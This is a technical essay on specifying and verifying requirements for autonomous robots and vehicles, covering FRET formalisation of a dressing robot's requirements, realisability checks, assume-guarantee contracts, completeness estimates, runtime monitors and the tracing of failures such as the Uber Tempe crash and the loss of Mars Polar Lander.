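"Immediately" also needs care, because it means "at the same moment in the sequence". Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this does not show that the physical robot reacts without delay. If each moment lasts a second, the formula cannot distinguish an arm that stops in a tenth of a second from one that takes nine-tenths. At 20 centimetres per second, the slower arm could travel 16 centimetres farther.

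### How 146 requirements became 117

Hazel Taylor and colleagues derived the dressing robot's 146 requirements, written in English, from the hazards identified in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021). The review applied SHARD's guide words to the robot's behaviour and used STPA for the user's actions.

Chakraborty and colleagues took ten weeks to translate all 146 requirements into FRETISH. Two researchers wrote the sentences, and two experts, one in robotic dressing and one in FRET, checked every one. Discussing unclear requirements with the dressing expert took about ten hours, or roughly four minutes per requirement. Nobody recorded how many points needed clarifying or how often the answers changed a sentence, so it is unclear how much these discussions contributed.

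The team ended with 117 unique sentences because it split some requirements and merged others. One requirement called for the robot to track the user's position, alert the user at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop. A supplier could have delivered any one of these and claimed to comply. The team split it into three duties:

- pause and remind the user to keep still when a collision is possible
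- alert a user who moves outside the robot's range
- make an emergency stop when there is a risk of collision

The original requirement mentioned neither a pause nor a reminder, so the team added these as well as splitting it. The duty to pause matched a requirement from a different hazard, in which the user blocks the arm's path. The team counted the two as one requirement but kept the links to both hazards. Without those links, an engineer who later eliminated one hazard might delete a requirement still needed for the other.

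Merging can also lose information. One requirement was to listen for the user's voice while the robot is talking, and another was to stop talking when the user speaks. Both became the same sentence, under which the robot stops its audio when it detects speech. A robot with no microphone would never detect speech, so it would satisfy the sentence while doing neither job. (The figure of 117 adds up the counts from six categories. Three sentences appear in more than one category, so the number of different sentences may be slightly lower.)

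FRET required the team to choose a timing for almost every requirement. "Immediately" and "before" account for 82 of the 117 sentences (70%). The "before" sentences put events in order. For example, the robot must have dressed the person correctly before the task counts as complete. A robot that never finished the task would also meet this requirement, like the shuttle that never leaves its depot. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reviews four earlier case studies, in which "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint" were the most common timings. Close contact with people may explain the difference, but one robot is too little evidence to establish that.

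### Where 30 seconds and 0.9 came from

Vague terms such as "timely" must be made measurable before a requirement can be written as a formula. The team replaced "in a timely manner" with "within 30 seconds" in the requirement that the robot take corrective action, and with "within 5 ticks" (time steps) in another requirement. They also replaced "a high level of accuracy" with a probability of at least 0.9 in the requirement that the robot detect potential collisions with the user.

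These numbers came from the dressing expert's experience of laboratory experiments. That is better than a guess, but Chakraborty and colleagues report no calculation that connects either number to harm. Thirty seconds may suit a robot that is waiting for someone to lower an elbow, but it would be far too long if a twisted sleeve were pulling on the person's shoulder. The requirement does not distinguish the two cases. If the robots in a care home came close to hitting someone twenty times a day, they could fail to detect two of those occasions and still meet the 0.9 requirement. To judge whether that is acceptable, the team would need to know how hard the arm can hit, and then work from a risk budget as for the driverless bus.

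Translating the requirement into logic turns the 30-second time limit into F[0,30], where F means "at this moment or a later one" and the brackets limit the search to the next 30 steps. Because the formula measures time in steps, the limit equals 30 seconds only if each step lasts one second.

The probability has a worse problem. FRET expresses it in a logic called PCTL*, in which P≥0.9[φ] means that, starting from the present state, φ holds in at least 90% of possible futures, weighted by how likely they are. Leaving out an outer layer, the collision requirement becomes:

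G(potential collision → P≥0.9[collision detected])

The brackets contain only a statement about the present. In any given state, the robot either has detected the collision or has not, so the probability is 1 or 0, and only 1 meets the 0.9 threshold. The formula therefore requires perfect detection, and a robot that detected 999 of 1,000 potential collisions would fail. Replacing "immediately" with "at the next timepoint" would make the 0.9 work as intended, because more than one next state is possible.

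Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, knew of this problem when they added probabilities to FRET. They rejected placing the probability just before the response because it would always produce this kind of all-or-nothing formula. They also rejected placing it at the start of the sentence. Suppose something strays onto the runway during one in every 1,000 take-offs, and the requirement is that, with probability 0.99, the aircraft detects any such incursion. The probability then covers the whole sentence, so an aircraft with no sensors complies, because 999 of every 1,000 take-offs have no incursion to detect. They therefore put the probability before the timing, where it applies only once an incursion has happened.

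Their version of FRET has 560 combinations of scope, condition, probability and timing, up from 160, and each has its own formula template. They tested the templates on randomly generated models by comparing each formula's result with a separate interpretation of the sentence. They also tried the language on 334 requirements from research and industry and found that it could express a wide range of them. These tests are good reason to trust the translation, but they cannot show whether a person who typed "immediately" chose the right timing.

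### Checking whether any system could comply

A set of requirements is realisable if some system could meet all of them, whatever the environment does within the stated assumptions. *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a controller for a tank that mixes liquids. One requirement is that the controller must open a valve when someone presses the start button while the liquid is below a certain level. Another is that it must close the same valve when someone presses the emergency button. If someone presses both buttons at the same moment while the liquid is below that level, the valve has to be open and closed at once.

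A search for plain contradictions would not find this clash, because both requirements hold in any run where nobody presses the buttons together. But the controller cannot stop people from doing so. A realisability check looks for exactly this kind of trap. It asks whether the system can reach a state s from which it can always continue, which Mavridou, Katis and colleagues call viable:

Viable(s) = ∀a. (A(s, a) ⇒ ∃s′. (G(s, a, s′) ∧ Viable(s′)))

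Here ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". For every input a that the assumptions A allow, there must be a next state s′ that is viable and meets the guarantees G (not the G that means "at every moment"). The set of requirements is realisable if the system can start in a viable state. To repair the mixer, a team could give the emergency button priority, or fit buttons that nobody can press together and record that as an assumption.

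The dressing study found a similar conflict between two requirements. When a command is ambiguous or risky, the robot must confirm it immediately. When a spoken command is incomplete or background noise drowns it out, the robot must use more than one channel, such as speech and a touchscreen, before confirming. If a loud radio makes a command ambiguous, both requirements apply, so the robot must confirm immediately but also use more than one channel first.

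Chakraborty and colleagues propose replacing the duty to confirm immediately with a duty to use several channels before confirming. This removes the contradiction but also the duty to confirm. Other requirements cover checking a command before carrying it out, so the robot may still be safe. The requirement could keep the duty by giving the robot a few seconds to use a second channel and then requiring it to confirm. The researchers ran the check again after their repair but did not report the result, so it is unknown whether the new sentence resolved the contradiction or caused another.

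Requirements more often failed at the first moment of a run. Four groups of requirements failed there in the safety category alone, and the same problem appeared in three other categories. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute these failures to missing assumptions about how the robot starts. If the designers expect the robot to start with an empty gripper and nobody within reach, they have to write that down, and somebody has to keep people clear at every start.

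The checking program also crashed on one group of safety requirements and ran out of time on two others, so those three groups neither passed nor failed. Rozier (2016) explains in *Specification* that such checks are hard because, in the worst case, the time they need grows doubly exponentially with the size of the requirements.

The check also ignores probabilities, treating "nine times out of ten" as "always". This doesn't affect the clash over confirming commands, because once the robot has confirmed, the chance that it will use another channel first is zero. Elsewhere, the check could produce false alarms about requirements that allow occasional failure.

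Finally, the team checked each category of requirements separately. FRET can safely split a set of requirements into groups that constrain different outputs, but these categories are based on kinds of teamwork, such as communication or safety. A communication requirement and a safety requirement can both constrain the arm, and separate checks would miss a conflict between them.

### Patterns from space missions

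Teams can write recurring requirements from patterns, which are tested templates, instead of starting from scratch. In *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) collected 116 requirements from 14 publications and compared them with an existing catalogue of patterns for robots. Many fitted the catalogue, and for the rest they added variants and five new patterns. The new patterns cover moving through mission phases in order, transmitting data, reconnecting, staying inside a perimeter and keeping out of a zone.

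The sources often left out timing, so the researchers mostly inferred it from what they knew of the mission. For example, Int-Ball2, a flying camera on the International Space Station, returns to its dock when its battery is low. The FRETISH version requires it to enter recharge mode "at the next timepoint". That is a sensible reading, but a designer might prefer to let it finish a ten-second recording first.

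Two of their published examples contain errors that a grammar check would not catch. SPHERES, a set of small satellites inside the space station, had to stay within a two-metre cube. The formal version requires x, y and z each to be less than 2 but sets no lower limit, so a satellite at x = −50 would comply. In the other example, the Perseverance rover's parachute should open once the spacecraft has reached a safe velocity, using its estimated position. The formal condition compares two distances and does not include velocity. These requirements come from a research catalogue and never controlled a spacecraft, but anyone who reused them would copy errors that look authoritative.

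### Contracts between suppliers

The arm of a dressing robot and the unit that tracks the user may come from different companies. The integrator can give each one an assume-guarantee contract, written (A, G). As long as its surroundings satisfy the assumptions A, the component must deliver the guarantees G. With illustrative numbers:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking unit | At least 200 lux of light on the user | Reports a loss of tracking within 0.1 s |
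| Arm | A report reaches it as soon as the tracking unit sends it | Stops within 0.3 s of the report |

Together, these contracts ensure that the arm stops within 0.4 seconds of a loss of tracking in a room with enough light. Each supplier can then refine its own contract into something more detailed. A new contract (A′, G′) can safely replace (A, G) if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

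A ⇒ A′ and G′ ⇒ G

An infrared camera that works in the dark and reports within 0.05 seconds meets both conditions, so the supplier can fit it without consulting the maker of the arm. A cheaper camera that needs 500 lux does not meet both, however fast it is, because the integrator may have installed the robot in a room with only 300 lux. Pinto (2021), in *Assured Autonomy*, values contracts because they let companies develop components independently and offer more than one implementation.

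A contract places no restriction on a component once the contract's assumptions fail. Below 200 lux, the tracking unit could keep reporting that it detects the user and still comply. The integrator therefore needs either someone to guarantee the lighting or a light sensor that stops the robot when the light is too low.

Contracts can also conflict through a shared output. Suppose a third supplier's speech unit restarts the arm when the user says "carry on". If the user says this just as the tracking unit loses sight of them, one contract requires the arm to move and the other requires it to stop, although each can be met alone. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues proved that separate checks are enough when the contracts control no outputs in common and make the same assumptions about the inputs. An integrator can avoid the shared output by giving one component sole control of the arm and treating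 the others' messages as requests.

### Is specification the bottleneck?

Rozier argues that specification is the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems, because formal analysis depends entirely on the statements people give it. In one study of automated air traffic control, people spent more than 100 hours preparing the inputs, and the computer checked them in less than 10. A larger study took more than 1,000 hours of preparation and about 135 hours of computing, for 1,620 checks that averaged about five minutes each.

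These figures only partly support the argument, because the inputs included a model of the system as well as its requirements, and Rozier does not separate the two. The dressing study is more direct evidence, since work on the requirements alone took ten weeks, after other people had done the hazard analysis and written the requirements in English. Faster checking programs would not have shortened that work much.

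But removing the bottleneck would not ensure that the requirements are right. NASA's page for FRET says the tool's consistency checks help to ensure that requirements are "complete and correct". That is reasonable for some errors, because a clash means at least one requirement or assumption needs to change, but it is much too strong for completeness. Deleting a requirement can never make a realisable set unrealisable, so a set with omissions passes more easily than a complete one. For example, the mixer's designers could remove their clash by deleting the requirement for the emergency button.

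Rozier also recommends vacuity and coverage checks, which go further. A vacuity check looks for requirements that hold only because their trigger never occurs, so it could expose the problem with the dressing robot that has no microphone. A coverage check looks for system behaviour that no requirement addresses. Both usually need a model of the system and will miss any hazard the model omits. Rozier accepts that measuring completeness was still an open problem.

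It is also uncertain whether formalising requirements is worth the effort. Marie Farrell of the University of Manchester co-wrote the dressing, space and probability studies, and several of her co-authors develop FRET. None of the three studies compared its results with those of a team that spent the same time reviewing plain-English requirements. Some of the benefit in the dressing study probably came from having to ask an expert "how soon?" and "before what?", and a team could also ask those questions using EARS and a checklist.

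It makes sense to write every requirement as a structured sentence, and to also use logic where several requirements control the same output or where order and timing affect safety. The people who know the task can then review example runs instead of formulas. A carer who cannot read G(L → M) can still see from a table of four moments in a run that the robot should not have started moving again.

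Some omissions will come to light only when people carry out the task. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a robot whose hazard analysis had relied on simplified scenarios. Its developers wanted to refine the requirements, so they held trials in which one person dressed another. The refined list requires the robot to detect "excessive" force, but someone still has to set that limit in newtons.

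## Handling what cannot be known before deployment

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) file a report whenever a spacecraft behaves in a way testers or operators did not expect. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, looked for reports in which people had learned something new about a requirement. The testing reports came from the two Mars Exploration Rovers, and the flight reports from seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999.

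| What the report revealed | What the project changed | Testing (326 reports) | Flight (189 critical reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing requirement | Software | 35 | 11 |
| A missing requirement, usually from an unexpected interaction | Operating procedures | 3 | 7 |
| Someone had misunderstood correct behaviour | Documentation | 5 | 3 |
| Someone had misunderstood correct behaviour | Nothing | 22 | 4 |

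These reports make up about a fifth of the testing set and an eighth of the flight set. The shares are not comparable because the flight set contains only the most critical reports. When Lutz and Mikulski extended the testing set to 463 reports for their 2004 article, the number in the first row rose from 35 to 46.

The most informative flight cases are the eleven that led to new software requirements. Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* reports that none of these requirements corrected an earlier one. Seven dealt with rare events, such as a burst of debris that left a spacecraft unable to work out its position. The other four compensated for faulty or limited hardware. In one of these four cases, the software had switched off a failed unit. Engineers then realised that its two backups might fail in a worse way, so the software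 would need to be able to switch the least damaged unit back on.

Lutz and Mikulski found it hard to see how better early work could have prevented these changes, though they still recommended thorough hazard analysis and contingency planning. Their doubt is more convincing for the debris than for another of the seven, in which two redundant units failed and a message queue overflowed, because analysts routinely ask what happens if a backup fails too. The counts also leave out some of the worst omissions, because NASA lost two of the seven spacecraft at Mars and could not send them new software afterward.

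Misunderstandings can be dangerous even when the software works correctly. One tester expected a unit that was switched off to reject commands, but it carried them out when it restarted. A remote operator could make the same mistake by telling a frozen shuttle to creep forward and then giving up. The shuttle might carry out the command two minutes later, with someone standing in front of it. Lutz and Mikulski advise projects to treat such surprises in testing as warnings about what could happen in operation.

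They also prefer to put a new requirement into software when an error could do serious harm. Changing a procedure instead avoids the risk of altering critical code, but it relies on people to remember the procedure, and in several of the flight reports people had not followed one. Driverless systems have fewer people available to follow procedures.

### What "complete" can mean

A team cannot show that its requirements are absolutely complete, but it can claim that they cover every goal people have stated, every situation on a given list, or every kind of situation that occurs above a certain frequency. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

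Independent review can give a rough estimate of how many gaps remain. Suppose two reviewers search separately and find 20 and 15 gaps, with 10 in common. If their searches were independent, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. They have found 25 between them, so about five remain. But reviewers with the same training tend to notice the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

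**Scenario coverage** compares recorded or simulated situations with a list of scenario classes. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) divides the number of classes observed by the number in the model, and also lists the classes that never occurred. The missing classes are often more useful than the ratio, because a team can look for them. The ratio depends heavily on how finely the situations are divided into classes. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", can already give full coverage.

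Simulation can produce rare situations on demand, but the total distance driven in simulation is weak evidence of safety. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) object to treating a low risk per simulated mile as a near guarantee of safety, because some miles test the system far more than others. They want developers to show how simulated miles relate to real ones.

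Field data can include situations that nobody imagined. If a kind of situation makes up a fraction p of all scenarios, the chance that n independently recorded scenarios all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a situation that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, this chance falls to 5% after about 30,000 recorded scenarios. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) extends this reasoning to a set of categories. It adds one unseen category of a chosen frequency to the known ones, then estimates how many scenarios a data set needs to include them all.

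That calculation is optimistic if more than one category is missing. If there were a hundred unseen kinds of situation, each occurring once in 10,000 scenarios, 30,000 recordings would miss about five of them. The team would need about 76,000 recordings to be 95% sure of capturing all hundred, and more if the recordings were not independent, for instance because they all came from the same sunny month.

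A team can also estimate **how often new kinds of situation will appear**. A standard method, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose a shuttle has made 50,000 stops, and 20 kinds of situation have occurred only once. The chance of a new kind at the next stop is then about 1 in 2,500, or about one every three weeks at 120 stops a day. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new situation will be, and a team could lower it by using broader categories. But it shows that the shuttle needs a safe response to situations its developers have never seen.

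### Obstacle analysis

Analysts who use KAOS look for obstacles to each goal, and they can do the same for assumptions. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, define an obstacle as a condition that is possible in the domain and that, together with the known facts about the domain, makes the goal false. A set of obstacles O₁ to Oₙ is complete for a goal G if

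{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

Dom stands for the known facts about the domain. If none of the obstacles occurs and those facts are true, the goal must hold.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier use the textbook version of the Warsaw accident as their example, with the assumption that an aircraft moving on the runway has turning wheels. They derive three obstacles to this assumption: the wheels are not out, the wheels are blocked, or the aircraft is aquaplaning. The list is complete if the wheels always turn when none of these applies, so they stress that completeness depends on what people know about the domain. A team could have "proved" the list complete and still have missed the real landing, in which the aircraft touched down with one wing low.

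The same method works on the shuttle's assumption about traffic. The shuttle needs six seconds to pull out and its sensors have a range of 100 metres, so it relies on vehicles approaching at no more than 60 km/h. The analyst asks what could make a vehicle go faster. Two obvious answers are speeding drivers and, because the route ends at a hospital, ambulances.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe three broad ways to deal with an obstacle: eliminate it, make it less likely, or tolerate it. The operator could move the stop to a quieter road, or ask the city for speed humps. To tolerate the obstacle, the team could require the shuttle not to pull out while it detects a siren or flashing blue lights. This requirement has its own obstacles, such as an ambulance travelling without its siren. The analysis can continue indefinitely, so the team has to stop when it judges the remaining risks acceptable.

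*Using obstacle analysis to identify contingency requirements on an unpiloted aerial vehicle* (Lutz, Patterson-Hine and colleagues, 2006) describes applying a simplified version of obstacle analysis to two small NASA helicopters that were already flying while their requirements changed. The team worked forwards from possible failures to their effects, and backwards from unwanted events to their causes. One backward analysis concerned stereo vision, which needs a left and a right image. The left side had two cameras, so both had to fail before the left image was lost. But the analysis also listed excessive darkness or brightness as a cause of failure for each camera. A low sun could blind both at once, so the second camera offers less protection than it appears to. Lutz and colleagues found missing requirements this way, but did not claim to have found them all.

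### Degraded operation and safe stops

Some requirements can cover causes that nobody has listed, because they specify a response to the loss of an ability rather than to a particular cause. Many uncrewed aircraft responded to a lost radio link by ending the flight, sometimes with a hard landing. Lutz and colleagues describe a better requirement, that an uncrewed helicopter fly to a rally point chosen in advance and land normally. This response works whether the link was lost because of a broken antenna, a hill blocking the signal or a fault in equipment on the ground.

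A safe response can fail if the event that triggers it also disables something the response needs. For example, radio interference might block both the link and the satellite positioning that guides the helicopter to the rally point. Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection drone that has to fly without satellite positioning from the start. Its safe response is to retrace its path and land, which works only if no vehicle has since parked in the tunnel behind it.

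The spacecraft reports are good evidence for requirements of this kind. In six of the incidents that led to new software requirements, a safe mode or another protective response had already started. In each case, the engineers had not foreseen the problem but still had a working spacecraft to update.

A fallback also needs a trigger, because a robot carries on as normal if no check detects that it has lost an ability. Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, reviewed 31 studies on behaviour trees, a common way of organising a robot's actions as a branching set of checks and responses. They found that ordinary behaviour trees cope poorly when a robot must reason about uncertainty or reinterpret its mission, partly because developers usually have to write the recovery branches in advance.

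### Monitors for assumptions

When a system uses a monitor, its requirements must also state how quickly the monitor detects that an assumption has failed and how the system then responds. In Sifakis and Harel's design, a trusted monitor checks a complex system that nobody can fully verify. If the complex system breaks an essential rule, a switch hands control to a simpler, trusted controller that provides a minimal service. Control returns to the complex system once the monitor detects that it has recovered.

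The monitor has to act while the trusted controller can still prevent harm. Suppose a car travelling at 70 km/h comes within the shuttle's 100-metre range just as the shuttle starts to pull out. The car will arrive in 5.1 seconds, but the shuttle needs six seconds to get clear. If the monitor reacts in the first half-second, the shuttle has barely moved and can stay at the kerb. If it reacts after three seconds, a "safe stop" would leave the shuttle across the lane.

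Other monitors check over weeks whether an assumption is still realistic. Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, has experts estimate the probability of each obstacle and their own uncertainty. The running system then updates these estimates and can switch to a different countermeasure if they prove wrong. For example, the shuttle's team might assume that one vehicle in 1,000 exceeds 60 km/h, and so expect two among 2,000 vehicles. If that assumption were right, the chance of recording six or more would be under 2%. If the shuttle did record six, the operator could close the stop while someone measures the traffic properly.

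Monitors can miss the same things as the systems they check. If the shuttle's sensors tend to miss fast motorcycles, its speed records will miss them too, and the assumption will appear safer than it is. A roadside speed detector would provide better evidence. Tests of monitors have a similar weakness. In the space debris project that Farrell and colleagues describe, monitors detected faults that researchers had deliberately introduced, but they could introduce only faults they had thought of.

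### RELAX and requirements with tolerance

Some requirements can be relaxed temporarily so that more important ones still hold. *RELAX*, by Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, presents a structured language for specifying which requirements may be relaxed. Analysts first mark the requirements that must always hold, called invariants. They can then loosen others with phrases such as "as early as possible", "as many as possible" or "as close as possible to".

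The shuttle must never move while someone is caught in a doorway, so that requirement is an invariant. Its timetable can be more flexible:

> The shuttle SHALL leave the station AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO every 14 minutes.

Four fields record what the flexibility depends on:

| Field | Purpose | Entry for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| ENV | Conditions that matter, even if the system cannot measure them directly | How many people still want to board |
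| MON | What the system can measure | Camera at the stop, door sensors |
| REL | How the measurements indicate the conditions | People near the door who are moving towards it |
| DEP | Other requirements that a change would affect | Longest wait at the hospital, charging time |

The language uses fuzzy logic, like the fuzzy version of the SLEEC rules. If the team decides that "close to 14 minutes" fades to nothing at 9 and 19 minutes, the degree to which an interval of x minutes between those limits satisfies it is

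m(x) = 1 − |x − 14| / 5

An interval of 16 minutes scores 0.6. The formula does not determine whether 0.6 is acceptable, so the team has to set a pass mark. Without one, a tester would struggle to fail a shuttle that left after 40 minutes, because the developer could argue that nothing sooner was possible. A hard limit of, say, 25 minutes would rule out that argument, with a requirement to call for help if the shuttle cannot meet it.

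A larger danger is that a requirement that looks like a convenience may also support safety. Longer gaps between departures, for example, mean more crowded shuttles, with more passengers standing near the doors. The DEP field is the right place to record this dependency, but somebody has to notice it first. Whittle and colleagues value their language partly because it permits adaptations that nobody planned. Such adaptations are attractive in their examples, a smart office and an assisted-living home, but they are hard to assure at high levels, where assessors want to know in advance what the system may do.

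### Staged release

A team can also start in a narrow operating domain and widen it as evidence accumulates. The NASA helicopters first flew in restricted airspace among simulated buildings, with flights over populated areas planned for later. Their autonomy also grew in stages. At first, a pilot on the ground steered them around obstacles. Then software planned a path before each flight, and later it also accounted for objects that appeared during the flight.

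Staged release adds requirements at each step for what the team must observe before it widens the domain and what would make it go back. The shuttle might start in dry daylight with an attendant on board. Before allowing rain, the operator could require 50,000 stops with no unexplained emergency stop and a low estimated rate of new situations.

Evidence from one stage may not carry over to the next. For example, fifty thousand stops in dry weather will include very few umbrellas, so they provide little evidence of how the system handles umbrellas in the rain. Removing the attendant can also raise the assurance level that the system must meet. The team should therefore change one condition at a time where it can.

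Early stages are also far too short to confirm a limit like the driverless bus's one dangerous miss in 10 million hours. Staged release works well for exposing common surprises while few people are at risk, but developers need other evidence about rare ones.

### Fixed requirements or continual revision

Standards such as ISO 26262 recommend the V-model, in which engineers break requirements down into parts, build the parts, and then test them in stages up to the whole system. Sifakis and Harel argue that this model assumes the requirements are known and clear from the start. They consider that unrealistic even for complex systems without autonomy, because engineers usually modify existing systems instead of starting afresh. Autonomy adds to the problem, they argue, because designers cannot build a separate defence against every hazard, and they cite a list of 176 types of hazard for autonomous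 vehicles alone. They therefore favour relying more on checks while the system runs.

The case for fixing requirements first is that, in certification, a test result is evidence about a particular version of a system, measured against a particular requirement. If the requirement keeps changing, an assessor cannot tell what the evidence supports, and suppliers cannot tell what to build. Fixing the requirement also makes it harder for a team to change it later to suit the result. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, had a written limit of 1% on one kind of failure but passed a test that allowed 3%.

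The spacecraft studies support part of each position. New requirements kept appearing after launch, so a project that disbands its requirements team at launch is making a mistake. But all eleven new software requirements were additions, not replacements for earlier requirements that had proved wrong. This supports adding to a stable set of requirements much more strongly than it supports treating the whole set as provisional.

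Run-time checks also need a stable core. The monitor that Sifakis and Harel propose needs a definition of which rules are essential, and they say that developers must model and validate the monitor's trusted parts. They also accept that nobody has yet found a rigorous replacement for the V-model. The most workable arrangement is to fix a baseline for each release, keep its safety invariants especially stable, and revise the rest between releases as evidence comes in.

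### Revising a certified system

Change-impact analysis makes such revisions practical. The team starts from the requirement it wants to change and follows the traceability links back to the hazards and assumptions behind it, and forward to the design, code and tests that depend on it. It also looks for other functions that share the same hardware, data or outputs. It then decides which evidence still holds, redoes the work behind the rest, and gives the assessor its reasons for keeping or replacing evidence.

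Suppose the operator wants to raise the shuttle's speed limit in rain from 15 to 20 km/h, with the same half-second reaction time and braking at 4 m/s²:

| Linked item | Effect of the change | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | Rises from 4.3 m to 6.6 m | Repeat the braking tests on a wet road |
| Pedestrian detection in rain | Must succeed at least 2.3 m earlier | Test the detector at the longer distance |
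| Reaching a lay-by 400 m away in heavy rain | Takes 72 seconds instead of 96, but at a speed nobody has tested in heavy rain | Run new tests, or keep 15 km/h for heavy rain |
| Limit of 3 km/h just after the doors close | None | Keep the evidence and explain why it still applies |

The lay-by example shows why the team has to examine each link. On a quick reading, the team would count the shorter journey as an improvement and miss that the old tests no longer cover it.

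The analysis can follow only the links that people have recorded. Written assumptions help here, because an engineer can search them for every mention of 15 km/h.

Changing a learned component limits how much of the earlier evidence a team can keep. When programmers change one function in conventional software, they can often show that the others are unaffected. Retraining a pedestrian detector, however, can change its response to any image, even one unrelated to the reason for retraining, so the team has to repeat all the tests and compare the results for each group of pedestrians.

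## Tracing late failures back to requirements

After a failure, a team has to decide what to revise. Suppose the shuttle drags a passenger whose rucksack strap has caught in a door. Nobody may have thought of straps, or someone may have written a requirement that allowed too wide a gap. A good requirement may never have reached the door's supplier, or the supplier may have received it and delivered a door that did not meet it. A software update might prevent a repeat of this accident in all four cases, but the original mistake could remain and cause a different accident.

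### Five questions

The team can look for the mistake by asking five questions in order:

| Question | Repair if the answer is no | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Was the situation inside the stated operating conditions? | Make the system detect that it has left them and respond safely, or widen them and gather the evidence for that | Operational design domain, route and weather records |
| Was there a requirement for it? | Write one, then look for others that the same oversight could have hidden | Requirements, hazard analysis |
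| Was the requirement right? | Correct it, along with the assumption or calculation behind it | Written assumptions, derivations of limits |
| Did it reach the component? | Restore the link, then check what else should have passed along it | Traceability records, supplier contracts |
| Was it met? | Repair the component, and the test that passed it | Test results, recordings from the failure |

The answers should come from the documents in force when the team released the version that failed, because people tidy up documents after an accident.

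The team also has to choose a requirement at the right level. Most systems have one broad enough to cover any accident, such as the UN regulation's rule that the driving system must not cause a collision. If the team uses only that rule, every collision the system causes counts as a failure to meet a requirement, and the team can't tell what to repair. The team should examine the most specific requirement that should have guided the component's designers.

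A failure outside the operating domain may still trace back to a requirement. If the shuttle skids in rain too heavy for its operating domain, the team should check whether there was a requirement to detect heavy rain and stop. If there was, the team should check whether it was right, reached the rain sensor's supplier and was met.

Sometimes every answer is yes, because the team had knowingly accepted a small risk. The driverless bus's budget allows one dangerous miss in 10 million hours. Even if the bus meets that limit exactly, it has about a one-in-four chance of at least one miss in its first 3 million hours, so a single miss in that time is weak evidence that anything is wrong. Two misses in the first 100,000 hours would be strong evidence, because a bus that exactly meets the limit has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of that.

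### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

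The collision happened within the conditions Uber had chosen for testing. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was on its second loop of an established test route, on a dry road with street lighting.

The gap was in the system's required behavior there, because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier movement when predicting her path, so it did not anticipate that she would walk in front of the car.

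The car had enough time to stop. At 45 mph, it covered about 110 metres in those 5.6 seconds. With half a second's delay and braking at 6 m/s², it could have stopped within about 44 metres.

The software did not treat the situation as an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in so that the system could check that a hazard was real or the operator could take over. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard in that situation. It hit the woman at 39 mph. Without the delay, full braking over about the last 22 metres would have cut the impact speed to roughly 23 mph and the collision energy to about a third, which might have saved her life. The delay made the collision worse, but most of the time for avoiding it had already passed because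 of the missing provision.

Uber used the delay to limit false braking and relied on the operator to watch the road, but she was looking down towards her phone. NTSB investigators described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, and found that Uber had not developed effective measures against it. Uber had also moved from two operators per car to one and switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was in control.

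The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Tracing the crash back to requirements serves a different purpose, so it doesn't conflict with these findings. A more attentive operator might have saved the woman, but the next version of the software would still have had no provision for people who cross in the middle of a block.

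The system was still in development, so gaps of this kind were to be expected, and the most urgent requirements were on how Uber ran its tests. In letters after the investigation, the NTSB (2019) urged Arizona to make developers submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate it before granting a permit. It also asked NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, to require safety self-assessments and to judge whether the safeguards were appropriate. A reviewer might have asked what the car would do if the operator looked away for five seconds.

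### Three spacecraft

The unfolding legs of NASA's Mars Polar Lander could produce a false touchdown signal. The lander disappeared on 3 December 1999. It sent no data during its descent, so the review board at JPL could identify only the most probable cause.

The lander's legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface. Ground tests had shown that this could jolt the touchdown sensors into giving a brief signal, and the software stored that signal. At 40 metres, when the software began to use the sensor data, the stored signal caused it to shut off the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

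The requirements for the whole lander barred the software from using touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, which should have prevented this. The software that flew used 40 metres. That restriction never reached the software requirements, so the programmers had no instruction to ignore early signals.

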